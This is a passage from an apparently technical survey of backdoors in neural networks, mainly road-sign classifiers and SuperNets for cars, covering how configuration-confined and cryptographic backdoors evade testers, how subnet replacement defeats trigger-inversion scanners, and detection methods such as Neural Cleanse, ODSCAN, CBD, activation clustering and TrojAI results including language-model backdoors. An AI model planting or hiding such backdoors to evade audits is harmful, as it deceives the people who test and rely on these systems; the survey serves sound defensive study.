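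Averaging over configurations can hide the backdoor even from a tester who has the trigger. In one attack on the largest configuration, the ASR was 99.4% in that configuration but averaged 1.8% over the 1,000 sampled configurations, below the clean SuperNet's mean. The mean was below the clean value in five of the twelve attacks, probably because the training had taught other configurations to label triggered signs correctly. A tester should therefore check the highest ASR among the configurations as well as the mean.

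### How many configurations would a tester have to sample?

Suppose a share *p* of all configurations would reveal the backdoor if someone tested them. A tester who draws configurations at random then needs 1/*p* draws on average. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the number of draws is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Oygenblik and colleagues published the number of detectable configurations per 1,000 and the average number of draws. The last column adds the number of draws needed for 95% confidence.

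| Target | Distance measure | Detectable per 1,000 | Average draws | Draws for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | None | 10 | 100 | 299 |
| | FLOP | 44 | 22.7 | 67 |
| | Edit | 6 | 167 | 498 |
| | Shared-parameter | 13 | 76.9 | 229 |
| Medium | None | 46 | 21.7 | 64 |
| | FLOP | 67 | 14.9 | 44 |
| | Edit | 32 | 31.2 | 93 |
| | Shared-parameter | 28 | 35.7 | 106 |
| Largest | None | 43 | 23.3 | 69 |
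| | FLOP | 66 | 15.2 | 44 |
| | Edit | 36 | 27.8 | 82 |
| | Shared-parameter | 4 | 250 | 748 |

A tester who stops after the average number of draws needed, 1/*p*, has only about a 63% chance of having found a detectable configuration. For the best-hidden backdoor, that average is 250 draws, and reaching a 95% chance takes 748.

The published figure of 66 draws is the mean of the twelve averages in the table. Two attacks, with 167 and 250 draws, account for more than half of the sum of those averages. The mean share of detectable configurations was 3.3%, which corresponds to about 30 draws on average and 90 for 95% confidence. Six of the twelve attacks needed fewer than 30 draws. The figure of 66 is correct for a tester who faces one of these attacks at random, but it is a poor estimate for a typical attack and far too low for the best-hidden one.

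In the table, the three attacks without a distance measure left an average of 33 detectable configurations per 1,000, the same as the nine attacks with one. Yet the previous section showed that the distance measures clearly reduced the backdoor's spread. The averages match because of how Oygenblik and colleagues define "detectable".

### What counts as a detection

They count a configuration as detectable if

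(ASR − μ) / σ > 2

where μ is the mean ASR in the clean SuperNet, 3.34%, and σ is the standard deviation of the ASR among the configurations sampled after the attack. If the published variances are in squared percentage points, the only reading that makes sense of them, σ was between 0.39 and 5.4 points. The bar for detection was therefore as low as 4.1% in some attacks and as high as 14.2% in another.

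A backdoor that spreads unevenly raises σ, which raises the ASR a configuration needs to be counted. This threshold was 14.2% in the attack on the medium configuration without a distance measure, but only 4.1% in the attack on the largest configuration with the shared-parameter measure. The counts in the table are therefore not comparable between attacks.

A threshold of 4.1% is also very close to the normal rate of 3.3%, and a tester would need roughly 2,000 triggered pictures to tell the two apart reliably. By the same formula, at least one configuration in the clean SuperNet would count as detectable, because the clean results vary so little that its ASR of 3.42% is more than three standard deviations above their mean.

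The larger problem is that the count assumes the tester already has the attacker's trigger. An auditor normally doesn't, and has to use a scanner that reconstructs the trigger or looks for other traces of it. Such a scanner may need a much stronger effect than an ASR of 4%. In the nine attacks with a distance measure, the highest ASR among the sampled configurations ranged from 8.5% to 46.1%. A scanner that needed 50% would have missed all nine attacks in every one of the 1,000 configurations. Finding none in 1,000 means the true share of detectable configurations could still be as high as about 0.3%. Even at that share, the tester would need about 330 draws on average to find one, and possibly many thousands if only the target and its closest relatives qualify.

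### Can scanners find weak backdoors?

Some evidence exists on how well scanners detect backdoors that work only part of the time, but it comes from language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme in which several teams built backdoor detectors. The evaluators measured the detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

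In a round on question answering, the backdoored models in the official test had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how well the backdoor worked. The evaluators later ran the same detectors on models whose backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so the detectors found weak backdoors almost as well as strong ones.

In a round on large language models, however, detectors were less reliable on weaker backdoors. The four best had a perfect ROC-AUC on models in which every backdoor had an ASR above 95%. On 12 models with lower rates, results varied widely, and the worst fell to about the level of guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and neither round involved images or SuperNets. A scanner might find a partly affected configuration, but an auditor can't assume it will without testing it on weak backdoors.

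Many backdoor detectors for image classifiers compute a statistic for each class and raise an alarm if one class stands out. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) explains how this can fail. When an attacker poisons only a small share of the training data, the backdoor may work well but leave too weak a signal in the statistic. A clean class with unusually distinctive features can also stand out, which can cause a false alarm in a clean model or hide the target class in a backdoored one.

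### How large is the search space?

So far the figures favour the attacker. The number of configurations, however, is often much smaller than the 10^19 of the original Once-for-All design.

Sahni, Varshini and colleagues (2021), in *CompOFA*, argue that most of those configurations are useless, because others are faster at the same accuracy or more accurate at the same speed. In their design, depth and width rise together. A stage has two layers of width 3, three layers of width 4, or four layers of width 6. With five stages and fixed filter sizes, this gives

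3^5 = 243 configurations

If each layer can still use any of three filter sizes, the number rises to (3² + 3³ + 3⁴)^5, or about 2 × 10^10. Sahni and colleagues found that the 243 configurations offered equally good combinations of speed and accuracy for a similar range of hardware.

Oygenblik and colleagues say they used CompOFA's MobileNetV3 SuperNet unchanged, which suggests 243 configurations, but their results suggest there are more. The "high" target has two stages with width 4 and only two layers, which the CompOFA rule forbids. The highest ASR among the 1,000 sampled configurations was also always below the target's, so the samples did not include the target. Each set of 1,000 random draws from 243 configurations would have had a 98% chance of including it. Either they deliberately left the target out, or they sampled from a larger set. If only depth and width vary, and they vary independently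 in each stage, the limit is the 59,049 given in the previous section.

If a scan takes ten minutes per configuration, an audit on one GPU would take about 40 hours for 243 configurations but 410 days for 59,049. Random sampling would make little sense in the smaller space, because testing all 243 configurations would take fewer scans than the 250 draws needed on average to find the best-hidden attack.

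Even 243 configurations may be more than a car uses. Sahni and colleagues note that differences in running time below some threshold, which can be 1 to 5 milliseconds in some applications, are indistinguishable from noise, so a scheduler gains little from having thousands of options. The number that matters is how many configurations are reachable, meaning that the scheduler can select them in the deployed system. If there are twelve, the tester can examine them all, and the attacker can no longer rely on the size of the SuperNet to hide the backdoor. The tester still has to find the backdoor in the right configuration without knowing the trigger.

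### Can an attacker make a backdoor that no test finds?

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is possible in some settings. Their results apply to efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, and the results depend on what the auditor can see. An auditor with black-box access can only choose inputs and observe outputs. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that an auditor with white-box access also has the weights and training data, and can still run every black-box test. A backdoor that stays hidden from a white-box auditor is therefore a more serious threat than one hidden only from a black-box auditor.

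The black-box proof applies to any model. It uses digital signatures, which software publishers use to show that an update is genuine. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The backdoored model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature and changes its answer only if it is. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, a tester would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption.

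Any search for this backdoor's trigger will fail, even if the searcher has the weights. But the weights might reveal the part of the model that checks signatures, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the method works in image classification but requires significant extra computation. A perception model has to process each frame quickly, so the added delay might itself reveal the backdoor.

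The white-box proofs cover far fewer models. One concerns random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with a single hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random and never change, and training sets only the weights out of it. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data, but replaces the random weights with others that look random and contain a secret pattern. Telling the two sets of weights apart would require solving lattice problems, which are hard enough that designers of quantum-resistant encryption rely on them. A second proof covers a similar network with more common units, which replace negative numbers with zero. It assumes that nobody can efficiently find a certain kind of faint pattern in high-dimensional random data, a problem called sparse PCA.

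Perception models have many layers, and training changes the weights in all of them, so neither proof applies to them directly. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the white-box result as a proof of concept. Its backdoor also has a practical weakness. The same change to the input triggers it on every picture, so an observer who has seen one triggered input can trigger it on any other.

According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Kalavasis and colleagues have since extended these results to arbitrary neural networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program to hide its inner workings, but this remains impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the cryptographic approach to convolutional networks and transformers, the two main kinds of image model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026)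 studies a stronger, statistical form of white-box undetectability, in which even unlimited computing power would not help the auditor. Its method requires a first layer of random weights that compresses the input. The theorems are getting closer to covering the models used in cars, but they do not show that an ordinary poisoned sign classifier is undetectable. If malware alters a vehicle's copy of a model after release, an auditor can still detect the change by comparing the copy with a trusted original.

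In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) used statistics to prove that no detector can work universally without assumptions about the attacker, except when the number of possible data values is very small. They add that detectors can still succeed in specific scenarios. An auditor should therefore ask which attacks a scanner's designers assumed, since it is impossible for a scanner to find every kind of backdoor.

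### When theory favours the defender

An attacker who works only through poisoned data has less freedom than the attackers in those proofs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors in which all information about the trigger enters the model through the labels of training examples. If the attacker's training procedure can teach a model to recognise the trigger from, say, 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 such examples can use the same procedure to learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a trigger that is too complex for such a defender to learn.

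Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger depended on a simple secret, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When it depended on a secret designed to be hard to learn, both stayed at chance. The attacks in Goldwasser's proofs avoid this limit because they change the random numbers or the model itself.

However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger from detecting that a backdoor exists, and proves nothing about detection. An auditor usually has no images containing the trigger before a driving model is deployed. After a series of accidents, investigators might recover some from the cars' cameras and use them to learn what the trigger looks like.

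Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who checks each input while the model is running. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker writes a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but differs from the original on at most a share ε of all inputs.
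4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on ε and on the VC dimension of the class of functions, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which some function in the class can produce every possible combination of labels. The defender's best chance of winning is

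max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Suppose the VC dimension is one million. If the backdoor changes one answer in a billion, VC × ε is 0.001 and the defender almost always wins. If it changes one in a million, the product is 1, and the defender may do no better than guessing.

In this game, a rarer backdoor is easier for the defender to catch. The defender already has the suspicious input and learns from random examples what the answer to it should be, repeating this several times and taking a majority vote. A rare backdoor leaves nearly all of those examples unaffected. But it is harder for an acceptance test to catch, because the test has to come across a triggered input by chance.

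Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for every efficiently learnable class of functions, and for some classes that are not efficiently learnable. But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, among other assumptions, no efficient defence works for all programs of moderate size. Neural networks can imitate such programs, so the same limit applies to neural networks in general.

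The game also requires the attacker's method to work for a random trigger. Without that rule, the original and backdoored functions could be interchangeable, so the defender couldn't tell which was which. The positive results do not carry over to attacks on cars where the attacker chooses the trigger, such as a sticker, before training starts.

### What certified detection guarantees

Certified detection guarantees that a test will find a backdoor if the backdoor meets certain conditions. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) introduced the first such detector, which needs a small set of clean pictures but no training data or examples of the trigger.

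CBD takes one picture from each class, adds random noise to it many times, and records which labels the model gives to the noisy versions. It then averages the results over all classes and uses the share of the most common label as the model's score. A clean model tends to label noisy stop signs as stop signs and noisy speed-limit signs as speed-limit signs, so no label dominates. In a backdoored model, the noise can push pictures from many classes towards the attacker's label. To decide what score is suspicious, the auditor uses the available pictures to train several clean models with the same architecture as the suspect model, then compares their scores with its score.

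The detector is certain to raise an alarm if

Δ < σ × (Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

Here Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any of the sample pictures, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes in pixel values. σ is now the strength of the noise, and *s* is the score that raises an alarm. π measures how well the trigger withstands noise. It is the share of noisy versions of a triggered picture that still get the attacker's label, taken from the picture where that share is lowest. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard bell curve.

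For example, Xiang and colleagues used a noise strength of 1.15 for German road signs. If *s* is 0.3 and π is 0.99, the right-hand side is 1.15 × (0.52 + 2.33), or about 3.3. A 4 × 4 pixel sticker that changes all three colour values in every pixel by half their range has a Δ of √(48 × 0.25), or about 3.5. Even a sticker this small falls outside the guarantee, although CBD might still detect it.

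The measured results on road signs show the same gap:

| Trigger | Detected | Guaranteed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Faint random pattern (Δ of at most 0.75) | 100% | 98% |
| Chessboard pattern | 95% | 85% |
| Pattern blended into the picture | 95% | 35% |
| Small square, as in *BadNets* | 90% | 15% |

The figures for the faint random pattern are the best across several noise settings. The guarantee is strongest for faint patterns spread over the picture and weakest for the small square, which of the four patterns most resembles a sticker on a sign.

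CBD also limits false alarms, but less strictly than its usual 5% significance level suggests. For the results in the table, Xiang and colleagues ignored the highest-scoring 20% of the clean comparison models as outliers, which makes the detector more sensitive. With many such models, the guaranteed limit on false alarms approaches 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 24%. They measured no false alarms on road signs but a false alarm rate of 25% on CIFAR-10.

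The guarantee does not cover models with several triggers or target classes, and in a SuperNet it applies to only one configuration at a time. Because π depends on the picture on which the trigger does worst, a configuration will usually get no guarantee if the trigger fails on even one sample picture. The partly affected configurations around a VillainNet target would rarely be covered, so the auditor would still have to run CBD on the target itself.

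## Can a scanner reconstruct the trigger?

An auditor who does not have the attacker's sticker can use trigger inversion to search for an input change that would act as a trigger. The change is usually a small pattern that makes the model give the same label to pictures of many different things. CBD, the certified detector in the previous section, gives the auditor only a score, while inversion also points to the attacker's label and produces a pattern the auditor can paste onto other pictures to check the result.

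### The smallest trigger for each class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version of trigger reconstruction that later scanners are compared with. Suppose someone wants to make a model read every road sign as "speed limit 50" by changing pixels. In a clean model, this takes a large change because it has to outweigh the evidence for all the other signs. In a backdoored model, the attacker's sticker is enough. The smallest change that works for the attacker's label is therefore no larger than the trigger, while other labels should need much larger changes.

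A candidate trigger in Neural Cleanse consists of a pattern of colours, Δ, and a mask, *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applying them to a picture *x* gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 0 the pixel stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a candidate label *y*, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

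over a set of clean pictures. Here ℓ measures how far the model's output *f*(*x*′) is from the candidate label, and |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels covered. The program adjusts λ, the weight on size, so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the pictures. It follows the model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output, so the auditor needs the weights as well as some clean pictures.

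Repeating the search for every class gives one mask per class. The anomaly index then measures how unusual each mask is:

index = |mask size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its anomaly index is above 2. The index is the distance between the mask's size and the median size, divided by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of these distances across all classes. MAD is multiplied by a constant so that the index is comparable to a number of standard deviations.

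The mask sizes in this example are invented:

| Class | Mask size (pixels) | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 62 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Yield | 58 | 4 | 0.3 |
| No entry | 70 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Priority road | 74 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Speed limit 30 | 66 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Speed limit 50 | 14 | 48 | 4.0 |
| Speed limit 80 | 54 | 8 | 0.7 |

The median mask size is 62 pixels and the median distance from it is 8, so the index is a mask's distance from the median divided by 11.9. Only "speed limit 50" stands out. With these numbers, any mask smaller than about 38 pixels would raise an alarm.

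Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored models that recognised digits, German road signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The trigger in the sign model was a white square of 4 × 4 pixels. Neural Cleanse flagged only the backdoor's target class out of 43 and found a mask of size 14.7 in the same corner, close to the true size of 16.

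The recovered pattern sometimes looks different from the original trigger. In two of the face models, it appeared in a different part of the picture and covered less than a fifth of the area. It is therefore only a clue to what sticker an investigator should look for on the road.

The threshold of 2 is also loose for models with many classes. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of clean classes would be flagged, or about one class in a 43-class sign model. The clean models in the tests had fewer false alarms than that, but in a backdoored model that recognised 1,283 people, Neural Cleanse flagged 23 clean classes along with the one the backdoor targeted.

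### Triggers that affect only one kind of sign

Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that makes the model misclassify images of every class. An attacker who only wants cars to run stop signs can train the model to ignore the trigger sticker on all other signs. The search must then find a pattern that also changes how the model classifies those signs, and the backdoor no longer helps keep the mask small.

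*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) compared several scanners on this problem. The table gives the share of backdoored road-sign classifiers that two of them detected. False alarm rates were 5% or lower.

| Trigger | Signs affected | Neural Cleanse | DeBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | All classes | 100% | 100% |
| Patch | One class | 21% | 100% |
| Pattern blended into the picture | All classes | 100% | 98% |
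| Pattern blended into the picture | One class | 33% | 76% |
| Photo filter | All classes | 51% | 96% |
| Photo filter | One class | 4% | 74% |

Most of the comparison figures come from an earlier paper, so the two scanners may not have been tested on exactly the same models. Still, the drop from 100% to 21% for a patch is too large to be explained by a difference in models.

DeBackdoor needs only black-box access to a model that outputs a probability for each class. Because it has no gradients, it searches by trial and error, using simulated annealing. It starts with a random patch and repeatedly makes a small random change, such as recolouring a pixel or moving the patch. It keeps every change that improves the result. Early on, it also keeps some that make the result worse, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre patch.

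Counting successes would be a poor guide for this search. If a change raises the probability of the attacker's label from 10% to 30% while "stop" stays at 60%, the label is still "stop" and the attack success rate (ASR) does not move. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smooth version of the ASR, the average over the pictures of

1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

where δ is the probability of the candidate label minus the highest probability of any other label, and λ now sets how sharply the score rises. In their tests, 32 clean pictures and 10,000 steps per class were enough. DeBackdoor reports a backdoor if the score exceeds 95%, whatever the results for the other classes, so it can also catch a model in which many classes are targets and none stands out. The published settings do not quite fit together, however. With the recommended λ of 0.6, the formula as printed cannot give more than 65%. Anyone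 who reimplements the method should set the threshold by testing clean models.

The program searches only for types of trigger specified in advance, such as patches, blended patterns, filters and warped images. Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software, which may miss a new kind of attack until that kind is added to its database.

### Objects that vanish, appear or move

An object detector is harder to scan than a sign classifier because its output also includes the position of each object. SSD, a widely used detector, proposes 8,732 boxes for a 300 × 300 pixel image, each with a class and a confidence score. It then discards boxes that have low confidence or duplicate a better one, leaving about eight in a typical photograph.

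A trigger can make such a model misclassify an object, miss it, detect a "ghost" object or put a bounding box in the wrong place. The auditor does not know which object the trigger affects, where the trigger must be placed or where a ghost would appear. An image of this size contains about two billion possible boxes, so the auditor cannot test every position for the trigger with every position for its effect.

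*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) treats all four effects as label changes. The detector labels the boxes it discards "background", so a car vanishes when its box changes from "car" to "background", and a ghost car appears when a box changes the other way. A displaced car involves both changes. The proposed boxes already cover almost every part of the image, so the scanner can check those instead of all two billion possible boxes. Cheng and colleagues also found that triggers usually work near the object they affect, even if they also work elsewhere, which limits the places to try.

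The scan has four steps:

1. Paste random patches on and near objects, note which wrong classes gain the most, and keep the five most promising pairs of true class and wrong class.
2. For each pair, optimise a patch to change the labels of all the boxes near the object. The patch is a polygon with an adjustable outline, because some backdoors respond only to a precise shape.
3. Give more weight to the boxes that have started to change, since these are probably the ones the attacker trained.
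4. Report a backdoor if the patch works on at least 60% of the images with a confidence of at least 0.8.

In a test on 304 clean and 290 backdoored object detectors, ODSCAN classified 94.7% correctly. It found 95% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean models. Neural Cleanse, adapted to object detectors, found 35% and wrongly flagged 20%. ODSCAN did worst on ghost-object backdoors, with a detection rate of 87.5%.

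Further tests brought the total to 334 clean and 360 backdoored models, and the ROC-AUC stayed above 0.9. Some of the added models had a trigger made of ordinary objects. In one example, the detector mistakes a traffic light for a bus when a sign is also in view. An attacker with such a backdoor would not have to place anything on the road. ODSCAN classified at least 95% of these models correctly. The detectors in these tests worked on everyday photographs, aerial images and synthetic scenes, and none of them came from a car.

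### The TrojAI contests

Researchers who test a scanner on models they trained themselves can end up tuning it to those models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to avoid this. According to the programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues (January 2026), the US standards institute NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models during the programme, about half of them with backdoors.

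The programme ran in rounds, each with its own task and types of trigger. Teams received practice models, then submitted their detectors as self-contained programs. NIST ran the detectors on hidden models, using machines without network access, so no team could examine a test model by hand. In the image rounds, many models classified synthetic traffic signs pasted onto street photographs. A model could contain up to four triggers, and some triggers worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. The evaluators also put triggers on signs of other classes without changing the labels, which taught the model to respond only under the right conditions.

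In the four image rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the best inversion methods reached a ROC-AUC of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.86 in a harder round in September 2022. In the first of two object detection rounds, the inversion method ODSCAN came second, with 0.951 against 0.963. In the second, which had more kinds of attack and more varied models, it came first, with 0.926 against 0.763. According to Reese and colleagues, the entry that beat ODSCAN in the first round was a customised version of it from the same group, so inversion won both rounds. Cheng and colleagues had suspected that this entry combined inversion with a classifier trained on example models.

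Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the contests, especially as models grew larger. Analysing the weights was faster but worked less well on large models. Inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds, but it has trouble with large or inconsistent triggers and with several triggers for the same label.

### Natural trojans and false alarms

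A natural trojan is a trigger-like weakness that ordinary training leaves in a clean model. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that has seen cows only on grass and learned to associate the two. Similarity between classes can also create a natural trojan. A few dark pixels turn a 3 into an 8, so a small mask may be enough to make a clean model classify "speed limit 30" as "speed limit 80". In one of TrojAI's object detection models, Cheng and colleagues found a patch that hid part of a sign and made the model misclassify it as a similar sign in 60% of cases, although nobody had planted the patch. Popovic and colleagues saw the same pattern in clean digit classifiers, where the search kept producing triggers for the digit 8.

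False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and the teams had to build filters for them. One filter, Ex-Ray, compares a suspicious trigger with the natural difference between two classes. It works roughly like this for a trigger that turns "30" signs into "80" signs:

1. Find the smallest set of units whose activations, when swapped between clean "30" and "80" pictures, also swap the labels. These units carry the natural difference.
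2. Do the same for clean "30" pictures and "30" pictures with the trigger.
3. If the two sets largely overlap, treat the trigger as natural, because it imitates features of a real "80" sign.

Ex-Ray's developers report that it raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. A yellow square that makes the model read "30" as "80" should activate quite different units from a real 8, so Ex-Ray would not filter out the alarm.

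ODSCAN relies on confidence instead. In a comparison of five planted triggers with five natural patches, the planted triggers produced an average confidence of over 0.95 and the natural patches 0.8. ODSCAN's threshold is also 0.8, so a fair number of natural patches probably pass this part of the test, and the scanner then has to reject them by their lower success rate.

Scanners look better in the contests than they would in a real audit, for two reasons. First, the evaluators trained their models to be accurate and hard to fool, which removes many natural trojans, and a supplier's model may have more of them. Second, about half of the contest models had backdoors, which is surely far more than among models on the market. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, a scanner with ODSCAN's error rates that checked 10,000 models would correctly flag about 95 and wrongly flag about 580, so only about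 one alarm in seven would be real.

Some developers plant a trigger as a watermark to prove that a model is theirs, not as an attack. Popovic and colleagues note that their scanner may report these triggers too.

### Why a narrow path is hard to find

The team that devised subnet replacement, the attack that overwrites one narrow path in a fixed model, tried Neural Cleanse on it. They used three versions of a wide image classifier (VGG-16): a clean one, one with a backdoor planted by poisoning, and one with a replaced path. Both backdoors had the same trigger and the target class "bird". Three searches for a "bird" trigger in each model gave these mask sizes:

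| Model | Mask sizes |
|---|---|
| Clean | 51.7, 55.4, 73.9 |
| Backdoor planted by poisoning | 4.1, 3.4, 3.2 |
| Backdoor planted by subnet replacement | 57.7, 44.2, 76.6 |

The masks for the poisoned model were tiny and matched the trigger. Those for the model with the replaced path were as large as in the clean model and looked like birds. They also worked about equally well on the clean model, so the search had found natural features of birds instead of the backdoor.

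The likely reason is that the search follows gradients. The score for "bird" is the sum of what the planted path contributes and what the rest of the network contributes, so the gradient is also a sum:

gradient of "bird" score ≈ gradient through the planted path + gradient through the rest

On a picture without the trigger, the path's output is close to zero and small changes to the pixels hardly affect it. The rest of the network responds to any pixel change that makes the picture more bird-like, so the search follows those larger gradients and never reaches the trigger. Poisoning trains the whole network on triggered pictures, which seems to leave a gradient that the search can follow. One TrojAI team has shown that attackers who control training can shrink this gradient too.

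This test covered one architecture and one trigger, but the explanation suggests that other scanners would have similar trouble. DeBackdoor does not use gradients, but its search still relies on a partly correct patch scoring better than a random one. That won't happen if the path stays inactive until nearly the whole trigger is present. ODSCAN's first step looks for side effects of poisoning, and subnet replacement does not poison the victim's model. Neither scanner's published tests include this attack. Until someone tests the scanners against it, an auditor should not treat a clean inversion scan as evidence that a fixed model has no planted path.

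### One scan for each configuration

A scanner has a better chance of reconstructing the trigger when the backdoor is confined to one configuration of a SuperNet, as long as the auditor scans that configuration. VillainNet trains the target configuration on poisoned pictures, which makes it close to an ordinary poisoned model. Configurations that differ greatly from the target may not contain the backdoor.

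The scanners described here examine one fixed model at a time, so scanning time grows with the number of configurations. The table extrapolates published running times to 12 configurations, an example of how many a scheduler might use, and to the 243 and 59,049 configurations of the two SuperNet designs discussed earlier. It assumes one GPU and 43 sign classes for DeBackdoor, which took about a minute per class on a road-sign model.

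| Scan | 1 configuration | 12 | 243 | 59,049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODSCAN, object detector | 7 minutes | 1.4 hours | 29 hours | 10 months |
| DeBackdoor, triggers that affect all signs | 43 minutes | 9 hours | 7 days | 5 years |
| DeBackdoor, triggers that affect one class of sign | 30 hours | 15 days | 10 months | 200 years |
| Neural Cleanse, adapted to object detectors | 51 hours | 25 days | 1.4 years | 340 years |

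The third row is so much higher because the auditor has to search each pair of true and false labels separately, which takes 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches instead of 43. The times come from different models and hardware, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable. For a dozen configurations, even the thorough DeBackdoor scan is practical, and an auditor can split the work across several GPUs. For tens of thousands, only ODSCAN comes close to being practical, and an auditor would have to scan a sample instead.

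Wang and colleagues cut the time needed to scan the face model with 1,283 people by 75%, from 5.2 hours to 1.3, by stopping every search early and then finishing only the 100 most suspicious ones and a random 100 for comparison. K-Arm, another method from TrojAI, keeps switching to the class whose search is progressing best, and reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier scanners.

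Once a search has found a suspicious pattern in one configuration of a SuperNet, the auditor can paste it onto 100 pictures and run them through every configuration. For 243 configurations, this takes 24,300 classifications, far fewer than a single DeBackdoor search needs for one class. If the pattern works in only a few similar configurations, a backdoor confined to them becomes a more likely explanation than a natural trojan, which should work more widely because the configurations share most of their training.

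## Do the network's activations reveal it?

A trigger can change a network's output only by changing some of its activations. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared activations in a clean and a backdoored classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. They ran clean and triggered pictures through both models and averaged the activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer. The highest average was 0.57 in the clean model and 1.71 in the backdoored one.

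That comparison used triggered pictures, which an auditor seldom has. A confined backdoor barely activates on clean pictures. In a subnet replacement attack, for example, the planted path adds almost nothing to the output until the trigger appears. An auditor who records activations on 10,000 clean road signs may see only a channel that stays near zero, as many harmless channels do. The auditor therefore has to find triggered pictures in the training data, get them from somewhere else, or activate the units artificially.

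### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for poisoned examples in the training data. A poisoned network labels a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of its digits, but labels a stop sign that way because of the sticker. The two kinds of picture get the same label for different reasons, so their activations should differ. The method has four steps:

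1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training picture through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. For each label, compress the activations of each picture to about ten numbers and split the pictures into two clusters.
4. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because the clustering algorithm always produces two clusters, even from clean data. Chen and colleagues tried three tests. The first uses the size of the smaller cluster, since clean classes tend to split more evenly than poisoned ones. The second uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. The third trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the pictures in that cluster. The retraining score is the number of these pictures that get their original label, divided by the number that get the most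 common other label. A score below 1 suggests poisoning.

They tested the method on the LISA collection of US road signs, using a trigger like a Post-it note. One attack used poisoned pictures of stop signs labelled "speed limit", and another used poisoned pictures of stop and speed-limit signs labelled "warning".

| Class | Data | Share in smaller cluster | Silhouette score | Retraining score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
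| Speed limit | Poisoned | 15% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Speed limit | Clean | 37% | 0.11 | 3.54 |
| Warning | Poisoned | 29% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Warning | Clean | 45% | 0.09 | 5.83 |

The clusters separated poisoned from clean signs perfectly, even among the warning signs, which include many different designs. Retraining also gave a clear result for both classes. The silhouette score hardly changed, although it worked better on most of the other datasets. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found the score unreliable for trigger-like weaknesses that nobody had planted. The study added such triggers to some sets of pictures, and many clean sets scored higher than those with triggers.

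An auditor can also look at the pictures in the smaller cluster. Chen and colleagues averaged the pictures in the poisoned "speed limit" cluster and got a recognisable stop sign with a note on it.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replace the clusters with a score for each training picture. For all the pictures with one label, they find the direction in which the activations vary most. If some of the pictures are poisoned, this direction tends to point from the clean pictures towards the poisoned ones. The score of picture *i* is

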